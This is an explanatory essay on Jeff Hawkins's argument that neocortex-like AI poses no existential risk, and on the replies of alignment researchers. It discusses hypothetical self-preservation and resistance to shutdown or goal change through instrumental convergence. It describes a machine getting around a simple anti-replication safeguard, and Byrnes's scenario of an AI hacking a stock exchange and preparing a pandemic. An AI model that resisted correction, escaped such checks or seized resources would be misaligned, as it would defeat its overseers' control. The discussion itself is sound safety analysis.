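# Jeff Hawkins's case that brain-like AI poses no existential risk

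## Hawkins's theory of the brain and his first reply to AI fears, 2014 to 2019

Jeff Hawkins is an American computer designer and neuroscientist. He argues that machines that work like the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, would pose no existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In his view, intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world. A model has no wishes, he says, so even a very intelligent machine would have none unless its designers added them. Several researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, dispute his conclusion. One of them, Steven Byrnes, says Hawkins first got him interested in the idea that neuroscience could lead to general AI.

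Hawkins founded the handheld computer makers Palm and Handspring. According to *Jeff Hawkins*, a conference biography from MIT Technology Review, he is often credited with starting the handheld industry, but his primary passion is neuroscience. He ran the Redwood Neuroscience Institute from 2002 to 2005, published the book *On Intelligence* with Sandra Blakeslee in 2004, and in 2005 co-founded Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex to build intelligent machines.

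### A model learned by moving

On episode 208 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, in August 2021, Hawkins gave the example of a person learning a new house by walking from room to room, opening doors and noticing what lies to the left and right. The visitor ends up with something close to an architect's model, which lets her imagine the view from a spot where she is not standing. In Hawkins's view, the more sophisticated the model, the smarter its owner. The model also produces predictions, which he thinks reveal its mistakes. Hawkins had never picked up the water bottle in front of him, for example, yet he expected the cap to turn a certain way and make a small noise as the plastic came apart. If it had turned the other way, he would have been surprised, looked closer and corrected his model.

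The movement need not be physical. Hawkins suggests that a mathematical AI might move through mathematical spaces, and that one operating on the internet might follow links and open files. Either way, a learner of this kind cannot just take in data passively, so something has to choose where it looks next.

The brain also has to record where it sensed each thing. Hawkins proposes that it does so with reference frames, coordinate systems that the neocortex attaches to whatever it knows. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024), a white paper on software that follows the theory, describes an object as a collection of features at locations, and gives the relative locations more weight than the features. Hawkins bases his proposed mechanism on grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that help an animal keep track of its position. Byrnes gives a simplified one-dimensional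 example with three groups of 9, 10 and 11 neurons, where one neuron is active in each group. A step to the right shifts the activity one neuron along in every group, and after the last neuron it returns to the first. Because no two of the group sizes share a factor, the same combination returns only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps, so 30 neurons can represent 990 positions. More and larger groups provide room for a separate map of every object. Hawkins extends the idea to abstract concepts such as logarithms, but Byrnes found that part of the account sketchier.

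Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory takes its name from his claim that each cortical column in the human neocortex is a complete modelling system with its own small patch of input, so no single place in the brain holds the model of a coffee cup. He puts the number of columns at about 150,000 and compares these small repeating units to grains of rice stacked side by side. One column's input is often not enough to identify an object. Numenta explains in *Jeff's new article in IEEE Spectrum*, a thread on the company's forum, that a column keeps every candidate that fits the input so far. Each new touch or glance rules out some candidates, and links to other columns rule out more. Hawkins calls this process voting. A person feeling an object in a closed box with one finger may need several touches to identify it, but often needs only one look, because the eye feeds a great many columns at once.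 Hawkins thinks that people are conscious only of the result of the vote, which would explain why the world seems steady although the eyes jump about three times a second.

In this theory, every column runs the same procedure. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued for this in 1978, saying that one patch of neocortex handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, while another handles hearing because it receives signals from the ears. Hawkins gave evidence for the idea in an earlier interview, his first on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Jeff Hawkins*, episode 25, July 2019). He said that the tissue looks much the same throughout the neocortex and across species, and that in people born blind, the region that would have handled vision takes on other functions. He also cited an experiment on developing animals in which signals from the eye were sent to a different part of the neocortex,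 and that part became a visual region.

Hawkins called this evidence overwhelming, a stronger claim than many neuroscientists would make. Fridman opened the same interview by mentioning critics who say the models lack a body of empirical support. Byrnes takes the idea of a single algorithm seriously but notes that the field has not agreed on it. The experiments are also more relevant to Mountcastle's claim than to Hawkins's own addition, that each column learns whole objects. His argument about AI risk could hold without that addition. It requires that one organ does the modelling and that the drives are located elsewhere.

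### The old brain

Hawkins puts them in the old brain, his name for everything outside the neocortex. It includes the brainstem, the cerebellum and the basal ganglia (a cluster of deep structures). It runs breathing and heart rate, controls basic behaviours like walking, and produces anger, hunger and lust. The neocortex, which he calls new because only mammals have one, handles vision, hearing, language, mathematics and engineering. By his figures, it makes up 70 to 75 percent of the human brain.

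Many neuroscientists reject this picture. Byrnes, who has collected their objections, points out that birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex, the pallium, and that the neuroscientist Paul Cisek traces its origin to the earliest proto-brains. Tegan McCaslin compared the bird pallium with the primate neocortex and found no obvious difference in intelligence when the number of neurons was equal. The thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus also take part in what Hawkins credits to the neocortex, and the "old" cerebellum and thalamus also grew massively in humans.

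Byrnes nevertheless thinks that Hawkins is right in spirit. To preserve the idea, he divides the brain by how each part gets its abilities instead of by evolutionary age. One part learns from scratch. At birth it is useless to the animal, like an artificial neural network with random weights, and it becomes useful with experience. Byrnes includes in this part the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, some of the basal ganglia, and parts of the thalamus and cerebellum. The other part, which he calls the steering subsystem, includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem and steers the part that learns.

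The repair keeps a boundary between learning and drives, but it makes Hawkins's account less simple, because several structures on his "old" side now belong to the learning machinery. An engineer who copied only the neocortex would leave out parts that the learner needs. Readers had raised a version of this worry long before. Kirkus Reviews wrote that the weakness of *On Intelligence* was its failure to consider how emotional and motivational circuits influence learning and memory. In *Response to Jeff Hawkins interview*, posted to Numenta's mailing list, Dillon Bender (2015) wrote that an isolated cortex "knows virtually nothing and can cause nothing" and requires structures such as the basal ganglia to learn perception and control. Bender was defending Hawkins, and his remark does imply that an isolated cortex is harmless, but it also implies that the cortex is useless until somebody connects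 it to something that acts.

### The first replies

Hawkins began to answer fears about AI soon after they reached a wide public. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal in ways that nobody could stop. Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, a sceptical piece from the period, complained that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had joined those who called such machines an existential threat. Musk had spoken of "summoning the demon," as the NZ Herald later recalled.

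Hawkins replied at the iHuman conference in December 2014. 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014) reports him telling the audience that a lot of smart people thought AI was really dangerous and that they were wrong. He was "far more worried about people in some lab making a new virus." 33rd Square took this to mean computer viruses, but the word "lab" suggests germs, and in later interviews he plainly means germs as well. In *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, the investor Steve Jurvetson, who spoke at the same event, quotes another report of the talk from the trade paper EE Times. In that report, Hawkins said that artificial intelligence is not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate is, and these two claims contain most of his later position.

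In March 2015 the technology news site Recode published Hawkins's essay "The Terminator Is Not Coming. The Future Will Thank Us." He and his business partner, Donna Dubinsky, appeared on the site's podcast the next year. In *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta* (2016), they explained why people should not fear a takeover by machines, and traced language, art and engineering to one learning algorithm. When the host, Kara Swisher, asked whether the human brain was getting better, Hawkins asked in turn how humanity could embrace more of the new brain and shed more of the old, according to *Jeff and Donna on Recode Decode Podcast*, a note on Numenta's forum. He considers the old brain a problem in people too, and sees no reason to build one into a machine.

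Hawkins expanded on this in the 2019 Fridman interview, saying that he was "not worried about existential threats at all", though he did worry about privacy, false beliefs and intelligent weapons. He accepted that machines could far outdo people. Engineers could, he said, make one that runs a million times faster than a brain, stores more, uses other senses or spreads its columns over many places. This did not alarm him because most people already live alongside others whose thinking they cannot follow. Few people can work through general relativity, for example, but Einstein still managed to explain the gist.

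Earlier in the same conversation he had traced the fear of death to genes and the old brain. A machine without these, he said, would not care whether it lived. It might sit "in a trance thinking about mathematics", or it might work on a construction job on Mars. "Just stick to the neocortex," he advised. The two examples are less alike than he suggests. The machine doing mathematics may need only time to think, but the builder needs materials, power and a way to deal with obstacles. Leaving out the fear of death removes one reason for a machine to resist shutdown, but the builder could still have another, because it can't finish its job if it is shut down.

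Hawkins also said that the people who talk of existential threats "really have no idea what intelligence is" and are not experts in the field. By 2019, this described his opponents poorly. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had already disputed the claim that only businesspeople and academics from other fields were worried, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, was worried too. Byrnes was impressed by the neuroscience in the interview but thought Hawkins was profoundly misinformed about the arguments for existential risk and who was making them.

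### Copying as the real danger

When Fridman raised the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips, Hawkins answered that we already face something similar in bacteria, which multiply without end, change constantly to get past our defences, and have killed huge numbers of people. He was far more worried about a super-virus from a laboratory than about any thinking machine. He said that adding intelligence to such a thing would limit its power and where it could go, whereas a bacterium is too small to see.

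In this argument, intelligence would be a burden to a germ. But people have held bacteria back largely by understanding them, and bacteria cannot study people in return. A replicator that could plan would not have that disadvantage.

Hawkins gives the fullest form of the argument in episode 208, where he separates two properties that he says people keep conflating. Self-replication is dangerous with "no intelligence required", since an engineered virus could wipe out humanity. Intelligence is a learned model, and he calls that side of the equation "not risky at all." He argues that computers do not replicate and therefore do not evolve, so no process would breed a will to survive into them. He thinks people miss the distinction because humans have both properties. We blame our intelligence for the damage we have done to other species, when our population of seven or eight billion also contributes.

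Fridman objected that companies would have a financial incentive to build self-replicating robots. They already automate their factories, he said, and the more capable the robots become, the more tempting it will be to let them build more robots. Hawkins accepted that this might be true, but said that editing viruses might be profitable too, and that society has to regulate such things. His own rule was "don't ever, ever create a self replicating system". He expected nobody to build a physical one within a century, because a factory that makes factories would have to mine its own materials, find its own energy and run its entire supply chain. If humans are still involved, he said, the system is not really replicating itself, unless it has somehow duped them.

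The point about factories is a good argument about robots but a weak one about software, because a program can copy itself without a mine or assembly line. It needs only access to a second computer that can run it. Hawkins partly allows for this, since he speaks of replication in "even the virtual world", and in 2019 he named computer viruses among the things nobody should make. By his strict definition, though, a computer virus would not count as a self-replicator, because it relies on machines that other people built and power. Nor would a biological virus, which can reproduce only by taking over the machinery of a living cell. If viruses are the model of the danger, the definition has to include things that replicate using machinery they did not make.

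Hardware still limits copying, because a large AI model needs a lot of memory and fast chips. It cannot spread to just any laptop as a small virus can, and the number of copies running at once depends on how many suitable machines exist. These limits slow copying and make it easier to notice, but the delay is far shorter than the century Hawkins gives the factories. *On Intelligence* had presented copying as an attraction. *The Future of Intelligence*, Montana State University's notes on the book's last chapter, lists "replicability" with speed and capacity among the things that could make intelligent machines so disruptive.

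His rule against self-replicating systems is therefore harder to follow than it sounds. An engineer can read a simple program's code and check that nothing in it makes copies. But a machine intelligent enough to operate computers in general would know how to copy and run its own program, even if no one had designed it to replicate. Whether it did so would depend on what it had access to and what it was trying to do.

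## The full argument in A Thousand Brains and the interviews of 2021

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argues that a machine will not try to do anything unless somebody gives it a goal. He makes the case in two chapters, one on the future of machine intelligence and one on its existential risks. He does not number his steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability of a system to learn a model of the world.
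2. A model has no goals, values or emotions of its own. Whatever uses the model supplies them.
3. In people, the old brain supplies them. Evolution favoured drives such as hunger and the wish to survive because animals that had them left more offspring.
4. Designers can build the equivalent of a neocortex without copying those drives, and a machine that does not replicate or evolve will not develop them by itself.
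5. Therefore an intelligent machine will have only the motives that its designers give it.

Hawkins concludes from this that intelligent machines pose no existential threat. This conclusion requires a further assumption, because designers might give a machine a motive that turns out to be disastrous. He argues that nobody sensible would do so and that people could stop such a machine.

Step 1 is a definition, and some people would define intelligence differently, for example as skill at reaching goals. The choice of definition matters little, because if a machine needs goals to be useful, engineers will give it goals whether or not they count as part of intelligence.

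### The map and its user

Hawkins supports step 2 by comparing the neocortex's model of the world to a map. Explorers from the sixteenth to the twentieth century worked to map the Earth accurately. A ruthless general could use their map to surround an enemy army, and a trader could use it to exchange goods peacefully. Hawkins allows that some maps suit war better than trade, but says the wish to do either comes from the person holding the map. He thinks the old brain uses the neocortex's model in the same way, so a person with an aggressive old brain will use it to be aggressive more effectively, and a person with a benevolent one will use it to do more good.

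The map analogy works well for the neocortex but less well for a whole machine, because a robot would contain both the map and the map's user. Hawkins knows this, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he called a map "inert" and said that engineers would have to embed the model in something before it could do anything. The analogy therefore helps identify which part of a robot would hold its goals, but it gives no reason to expect those goals to be good.

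He also doubts that anyone would install human drives by accident, since he considers emotions far harder to engineer than intelligence. The old brain contains many organs, such as the amygdala and the hypothalamus, each with its own design, while the neocortex consists of many copies of one small element, the cortical column. Once engineers can build one column, they can add more. If he is right, a machine is unlikely to end up with jealousy or rage by accident. But motives may then also be the hardest part of the machine to get right, a possibility Hawkins does not pursue.

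### What a useful machine needs

Hawkins proposes building machines that combine an equivalent of the neocortex with a body and some functions of the old brain. The body can be a robot, a car or a program that explores the internet, as long as it can move its sensors. He imagines one machine that uses sensors all over the Earth to understand the weather the way people understand a smartphone. Another would work inside living cells, prodding proteins to learn how they behave and eventually repairing damaged ones.

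Hawkins wants intelligent machines to have the old brain's equivalent of basic movements, safety and goals. The neocortex controls no muscles directly, and he says it learns to string together existing behaviours rather than create new ones. A drone that delivers emergency supplies would therefore need built-in routines for stable flight, landing and avoiding obstacles. Its intelligent part could then concentrate on deciding which areas needed help most.

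Hawkins's example of a machine with goals is a team of robots that builds a habitat for people on Mars. He writes that nobody would want to send the robots there and find them "lying around in the sunlight all day". He explicitly concedes that intelligent machines need goals and motivations, but this is easy to miss because the book so often repeats that intelligence has none.

To explain how goals and a model work together, Hawkins writes a conversation between the parts of a hungry person's brain. The old brain wants food. The neocortex replies that two nearby places had food in the past. The route to one follows a river, and the route to the other crosses an open field where tigers live. The neocortex reports this calmly and has no preference. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that raise the heart rate. It may also release chemicals called neuromodulators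 into broad areas of the neocortex. Hawkins translates their message as "Whatever you were just thinking, DON'T do that."

In this story, the old brain starts the search for food, the neocortex does the planning, and the old brain then vetoes a route. A Mars robot would need something to do both of the old brain's jobs. Hawkins says designers would have to create specific mechanisms for goals, but he does not describe one that would give a robot the goal of finishing a habitat.

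Hawkins says that a machine's goals could be fixed, like the desire to eat, or learned, like a society's idea of a good life. Learned goals fit badly with step 5. Parents and teachers influence what a child comes to want but don't choose it, and they are often surprised by the result. A designer who let a machine learn its goals might be surprised by the result too.

Hawkins wants the goals to rest on safeguards. He quotes Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his science fiction, which require a robot to avoid harming people, to obey people unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself when the other two laws permit. Hawkins names only the first two as a foundation for goals, which makes sense, because the third would give the robot the wish to survive that he wants to leave out. His example of a safeguard is his own car, which follows his pedals until it detects an obstacle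 he is about to hit, then overrides him and brakes. He mentions safeguards only for completeness, since he thinks any product needs them.

Automatic braking is an unusually easy safeguard to specify, though. Engineers can define an imminent collision by distance and speed, but they have no comparable measure of "harm to a human being". Asimov built many of his plots on robots that followed the laws with unwelcome results.

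### The intelligence explosion

Hawkins thinks fears of extinction come largely from two scenarios. One is the intelligence explosion, in which people build machines that surpass them at nearly everything, including designing machines. Those machines design better ones, each generation arrives sooner than the last, and soon nobody can understand what the machines are doing.

Hawkins answers that knowledge takes time to acquire, however fast the learner thinks. "With few exceptions," he writes, learning new ideas and skills requires physical contact with the world. Astronomers had to build a new type of telescope and collect data for several years to discover how common planets are around other stars. A helicopter pilot has to practise, and so does anyone who runs a chip factory, because production goes wrong in subtle ways that experts learn from experience. Neurons need at least five milliseconds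 to do anything useful, and transistors can work almost a million times faster. But a fast-thinking robot can't drill through metal any quicker, and a fast-thinking neuroscientist still has to wait for somebody to train the rats. Hawkins suggests that robots might prepare Mars several times faster than people could, but not a million times faster. He concludes that "there can't be an explosion of intelligence" in which machines suddenly know much more than people do.

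This is a good argument against the idea that a machine could understand everything within a day of being switched on, but a weaker one against rapid progress in particular fields. Hawkins makes an exception for mathematics, and he says that a machine exploring the web could learn very fast. AI research, the field that matters most to an intelligence explosion, may be another exception, since most of its experiments run on computers. Hawkins points out that his team's simulations take days to run, but that is still much faster than building a telescope.

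He also says that engineers might spend years training one Mars robot and then copy its learned connections into a dozen identical machines, so only the first would need training. Human apprentices each have to learn from scratch.

Hawkins also calls superhuman intelligence impossible, but he defines it as surpassing people in every way and on every task. Such a machine would have to fly every type of aeroplane, speak every language and know the architecture of every city. It would also fall behind whenever a scientist made an experimental discovery, unless machines had replaced all the scientists. A machine could fall short of this definition and still be very dangerous. Hawkins accepts elsewhere in the chapter that some machines will be "smarter, faster, and more capable than humans", so his case that they are harmless must depend on their motives.

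### Goal misalignment

The other scenario is goal misalignment, in which people cannot stop a machine from pursuing a goal that harms them. Hawkins compares it to Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and does not know how to stop it. When he attacks it with an axe, more brooms appear and bring more water. The paperclip thought experiment is a modern version of the story.

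Hawkins says this depends on two improbable things. The machine must accept the first request but ignore later ones, and it must be able to commandeer enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. He sees no reason why anyone would design a machine that ignores later requests. He compares such a machine to a self-driving car that accepts a destination, refuses any request to stop or go elsewhere, locks the doors and disconnects the brake pedal. He grants that somebody could build such a car and that it might hurt people, but says it could not take over the world. He says a machine would need to control most of the world's communications, production and transport to do that.

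He then considers blackmail. A machine in charge of nuclear weapons could threaten to blow everyone up if anyone tried to stop it, and one that controlled most of the internet could threaten to disrupt communications and commerce. His answer is to treat machines as we treat people. No single person controls the internet, and launching a nuclear missile takes more than one person. In his view, no machine can seize the world's resources "unless we let it."

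The precaution is sensible, but his own example undermines the condition he has just set. A machine with nuclear weapons could prevent people from stopping it without controlling most of the world's factories and transport. Having one sufficiently dangerous thing, or access to the people who control it, would be enough.

The second condition also gives less protection than it seems to when considered alone, because the first can make it more likely. The chance that both hold is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given the first*. Suppose each looks like a one-in-a-hundred event. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is one in ten thousand. But a machine determined to finish its task despite new orders has a reason to acquire resources and keep people away from the off switch, as researchers who write about instrumental convergence argue. If it succeeded half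 the time, the chance of both would be one in two hundred. These numbers are only illustrative, and the machine might still fail because it lacked the ability.

Hawkins also answers the argument that people today should perhaps not trust their sense of security about machines, because indigenous peoples often felt secure until foreigners arrived with superior weapons and technology. He sees some truth in this but blames the invaders' greed and desire for fame and dominance, which he calls old-brain drives, rather than their intelligence. He adds that introduced diseases killed more indigenous people than the invaders did directly.

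The point about disease shows that something can kill on a vast scale without being intelligent, but not that an intelligent thing with a goal is safe. Destruction doesn't require greed or hatred either, since people have driven many species to extinction while clearing land for farms. In the introduction to the next part of the book, Hawkins names human intelligence as the cause of today's rapid extinctions and changing climate, and calls it an existential threat. He could reply that human intelligence comes with an old brain. But a farmer clearing a field may be thinking only about the harvest, and a useful machine would have goals too.

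### Harris and Fridman press him

In July 2021 Hawkins argued about these chapters with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris on episode 255 of Making Sense. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account of the conversation, Harris pressed him on speed and complexity, arguing that if machines think many times faster than people, even their builders will not understand what is going on inside them, and that there must be countless ways to stumble into danger. Hawkins replied that there was risk but not existential risk. He said people who feared existential risk "don't understand what intelligence is" and confuse an intelligent machine with the way humans have treated animals and one another. He thought such a machine would be much more like a smart computer. Engineers could put bad things into computers, he said, just as they could make bad cars, but "we don't do that."

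The listener was not reassured, and objected that a society's norms can break down. The comparison with cars has another weakness. Manufacturers have often unintentionally sold unsafe cars, then recalled them after accidents. This works because a faulty car does not try to avoid the recall. The comparison assumes that a faulty intelligent machine would not try either, which is the claim of Hawkins's that Harris was questioning.

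A month later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman raised Hawkins's disagreement with Harris and asked Hawkins for his own intuition. Hawkins objected to the word "intuition", as he had when Harris used it. He said he was talking about something he was building and understood "completely or at least well enough" to know what it would do. Other people, he said, were filling a gap in their knowledge by imagining a human or an animal.

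His example of such knowledge was the register, a small storage unit inside a computer's processor. He cannot predict everything people will do with a computer, which might include writing viruses, but he knows that no software will ever make it add a register to itself. Similarly, he said, some uses of an intelligent machine are unpredictable, but other things, such as the machine inventing its own purposes, are impossible unless somebody makes them happen.

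He is right about the register, but a register is hardware. Most of what a computer does depends on its software, which can change while the hardware stays the same. A program can simulate a computer that has more registers than the real one. The analogy would support Hawkins if a machine's goals were fixed like its circuits, but he allows in the book that goals could be learned. His knowledge is also mostly about the part that learns the model. When asked on the podcast what goal an intelligent machine would have, he said it depended on the application. He may know that an artificial neocortex will have no goals of its own and still not know how a company's robot will behave once it is given a job.

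Fridman suspected that a machine might come to value its own survival because it was useful. The Stoics meditated on death, he said, and a sense of urgency might help a machine accomplish its goals when it could otherwise become lazy. Hawkins answered that nobody learns to want to live. Evolution builds the desire in, and even the hummingbird in his garden cares about its offspring. He conceded that a neocortex might be useless without some motivation, but insisted that it would never reason from understanding the world to wanting to survive. In the book, Hawkins expects brain-like machines to be conscious but would have no concerns about unplugging one, because people switch off every night when they sleep and a machine without an old brain would not fear death.

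Hawkins and Fridman were partly talking about different things. Hawkins was explaining why a machine would not *fear* death, and he has a good case. Fridman was asking whether a machine might treat survival as a means to another goal, as a robot would if it had a building to finish.

Fridman's other example was the recommender system, which chooses what people see on Twitter or TikTok. An engineer could understand exactly how an early one worked and still fail to foresee how it would change society when millions of people used it. Fridman asked whether an artificial neocortex that "goes viral" could destroy the world. Hawkins said no, but immediately added that "AI is a dangerous technology", perhaps an especially dangerous one, and that he was "totally worried" about it. People could apply it badly or fail to understand the consequences. But he denied that the AI would create an existential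 risk on its own, and said this was the only place he disagreed with other people.

When Fridman raised the commercial pressure to build self-replicating robots, Hawkins called for regulation and added that intelligent machines might help society understand and reduce such risks. Companies also have a commercial reason to give machines ambitious goals and little supervision, since a Mars robot that keeps asking for instructions is less useful than one that works on its own.

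### The narrow claim and the broad one

Near the end of this exchange, Fridman said that AI systems should sometimes say no. Hawkins agreed, noting that his car already does so when it brakes for an obstacle, because its engineers programmed it to. He denied only that a machine would ignore people because it had "come up with its own goals" and did not care about theirs. His narrow claim is that an AI will not decide by itself to defy or destroy humanity.

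People often take Hawkins to be saying that AI is safe, which is broader than his claim that brain-like AI poses no existential risk. The title of *Nothing to worry about in AGI* is an example, although the same piece quotes Hawkins telling Harris, "I do worry about it a lot." His own wording encourages the mistake. At the end of the chapter on existential risk, he promises that "We will not lose control", one paragraph after warning about millions of autonomous weapons and the use of intelligent machines for propaganda and political control. Hawkins proposes enforceable international agreements to address those dangers, like the ones on chemical weapons. He opposes a ban on AI research because he thinks it would be difficult and humanity may need intelligent machines to survive in the long term.

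Even if the narrow claim is true, it does not rule out existential risk from AI, because people could use a perfectly obedient machine to cause a catastrophe. Hawkins thinks such misuse is unlikely to kill everyone, but gives little argument for that. The machine he imagines manipulating proteins inside living cells could also greatly help someone design the kind of virus he fears far more than AI.

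## The replies of alignment researchers, 2019 to 2021

Alignment researchers accept Hawkins's premise that intelligence and goals are separate, which they call the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which accepts any address as its destination and will not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 if it becomes a better driver.

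Hawkins finds the separation of intelligence from goals reassuring, because it means a machine will not become greedy or ambitious just by becoming smarter. Bostrom and Russell worry that intelligence will not make a machine decent either, and that if its designers give it a slightly wrong goal, more intelligence will make it better at reaching that goal. Both conclusions follow from the premise, and which one matters more depends on the goals that machines will actually have. Hawkins grants that useful machines will need some goals.

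The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell answers that the program might understand the trouble but have no reason to avoid it if its goal doesn't include avoiding it. A member of Numenta's forum argued similarly to Brooks that a coffee-fetching robot that stumbles over a baby has too poor a model of the world to count as intelligent. A better model would help the robot notice the baby, but Hawkins can't use this argument to show that the robot would care, because he holds that a model has no preferences about what it describes.

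### Survival as a means to an end

Bostrom paired the orthogonality thesis with a second one, instrumental convergence. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Byrnes notes that people generally credit the insight to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

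Russell used the idea in 2019 against two other sceptics, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook. Pinker had complained that people were projecting an alpha-male psychology onto machines. LeCun had said that AIs would have no self-preservation instinct or jealousy "unless we build these emotions into them." Russell replied that a machine can have a reason to avoid dying even if it does not mind dying, since "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead." LeCun's claim is so close to Hawkins's that this reply applies to both, though Russell was not writing about Hawkins.

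Russell's point would hold even if Hawkins were right about the fear of death. A machine able to plan could work out that survival is useful from its goal and its model of the world, both of which Hawkins wants it to have.

### Hawkins reads Russell

Byrnes complained in *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* (2019) that Hawkins did not know the arguments for existential risk. At a Numenta research meeting on 10 August 2020, Hawkins commented on a good source for those arguments, *Human Compatible*, the book from which Russell had adapted his article.

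Hawkins understood Russell to mean that a machine with an objective will always find a way to prevent people from stopping it. He found it hard to believe that a machine given one objective and then told to stop would ignore the new instruction. He said that he might pursue something aggressively himself, but would agree to stop if someone asked him to.

Byrnes replied on Numenta's forum that the claim, as Hawkins had put it, was "definitely too strong." A machine whose objective was to do whatever its overseer wanted would plausibly respect an off switch. To seize control of the switch, a machine would also need foresight, awareness of itself and its surroundings, and the ability to reason across different subjects. Researchers were looking for ways to make machines safe by limiting each of these abilities, but all the approaches had open problems.

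Byrnes then answered Hawkins's question about the new instruction. He agreed that a machine will follow a new objective once programmers have changed it, but argued that the danger comes earlier, while the machine still has its old objective and can foresee the change. He compared this to a novelist halfway through a masterpiece, who would not want to die before finishing it, or to have brain surgery that removed the desire to write.

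Hawkins's reply about saying OK is still a fair description of many people, who have several goals at once and drop some when asked. Byrnes agreed that humans have no single, all-consuming goal, but thought the argument needed only some long-term planning towards a strongly held goal, such as Hawkins's own goal of understanding the brain. He also suspected that programmers would give machines simpler goals than people have, because a single measure of success makes it easier to test a system, beat a benchmark or make money.

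A machine that could edit its own connections might simplify its goals further. Byrnes gave himself as an example. Whenever he reads about gestation crates, the cages in which farmers keep pregnant pigs, he resolves to stop eating pork, but the resolve fades. If he could edit his neocortex, he might make the resolve permanent, and after enough such edits he could end up a single-minded extremist. He offered this tentatively. It is more speculative than the novelist example because no animal has ever been able to edit its own brain in this way.

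One of Hawkins's colleagues at the meeting suggested having the machine propose its actions and wait for approval. Byrnes said this would be an amazing leap forward if anyone could make it happen. But he did not know how to guarantee that the proposals would never be false, manipulative or incomplete using only what a programmer would control, such as the inputs, the rewards and the learning algorithm's settings.

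### What goes into the Judge

Byrnes reviewed *A Thousand Brains* in March 2021. He accepted most of Hawkins's picture of the brain, but thought that building a machine along those lines could cause human extinction unless somebody first invented a way to control it, just as Enrico Fermi devised control rods before building the first nuclear reactor.

Byrnes began with Hawkins's dialogue about the hungry person and the tigers. In Byrnes's diagram of it, the neocortex proposes plans and another part, the Judge, scores them as good or bad. Hawkins's Mars robot needs a Judge too, so engineers have to decide what to put in it.

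Byrnes argued that designers can't simply use a second intelligent machine that understands what a Mars colony is as the Judge, because that machine would need motives of its own, which would raise the same problem again. He therefore supposed that the Judge would be a fairly simple algorithm written by people. One reader objected that it could instead be a complicated neural network trained to recognise patterns, which would need no motives. Byrnes agreed that this was possible and said he had simplified the matter for readers new to the field. But he did not know how anyone would train such a network, and asked whether they would show it 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of a machine resisting it.

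The reader's objection weakens this step, because a network can recognise many things without having any goals. But the difficulty remains, because the robot's planner would search for plans that the network scores highly, and some of those might be bad plans unlike any training example.

A simple Judge also has to score steps that it does not understand. Suppose the robot needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, which has run out. The robot has to think of ways to get some, and the Judge has to favour the promising ideas without knowing what a lubricant is. Byrnes's solution is to pass value backwards from the final goal:

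1. The Judge starts out scoring the Mars colony as good. (Byrnes does not know how engineers would arrange this.)
2. The neocortex imagines a plan in which an oxygen machine helps to make the colony possible. The Judge approves, and it memorises the pattern of activity that stands for "oxygen machine" as probably good.
3. The neocortex imagines a gear helping to complete the oxygen machine, so the Judge memorises the gear's pattern as good too.
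4. The same thing happens with the lubricant, and the robot now has a reason to look for some.

Byrnes thinks the human brain does something like this, partly in the basal ganglia. The mechanism lets a simple Judge guide a sophisticated planner, but it leaves the robot with two sets of values that can each go wrong, the rule people wrote and the long list of scores the Judge has stored.

Outer misalignment occurs when people write the wrong rule. Byrnes imagines a company that puts a machine in charge and, under pressure from shareholders' lawyers, has the machine's Judge score only a higher share price as good. The machine makes good business decisions for a year or two while it learns how to hack the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. It also prepares to engineer a pandemic so that no one can repair the computers afterwards. The early success is more instructive than the extravagant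 ending, because it would give the owners good reason to trust the rule.

In inner misalignment, the rule may be fine but the memorised scores drift away from it. For example, a robot that learned to value lubricant while building the oxygen machine might go on hoarding it after the colony had plenty. Byrnes's own example is Hawkins, whose motives come from his old brain but whose book recommends thwarting it, in a section called "How the neocortex can thwart the old brain". Byrnes found it remarkable that Hawkins could plan to thwart his own motivation system yet be baffled that anything might go wrong with a machine's.

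The example also exposes a tension in Hawkins's theory because, as Byrnes later pointed out, a neocortex with no goals would not want to thwart anything. If the wish to overrule hunger or aggression comes from another old-brain drive, then a system of drives can produce ambitions that work against some of those drives. If it comes from the neocortex, then a learned model can have goals. Neither answer supports Hawkins's claim that a machine will have only the motives its designers choose.

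### Safeguards against a cleverer machine

Hawkins had compared safeguards to the automatic brakes on his car. Byrnes wanted safeguards too, and asked what code would enforce Hawkins's rule against self-replication. An engineer could add a module that detects when the machine is copying its source code and stops the copying. But if the module is simple, a machine that has the goal of copying itself will look for a way around it, unlike a car with automatic brakes, and the machine is much more intelligent than the module.

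Byrnes would still install the module, which might prevent accidents early on, while the machine knows little. The module would keep working later only if the machine approved of it, perhaps enough to repair it when it broke. Engineers would then have to give the machine the right motives, which is the problem the module was supposed to make less urgent.

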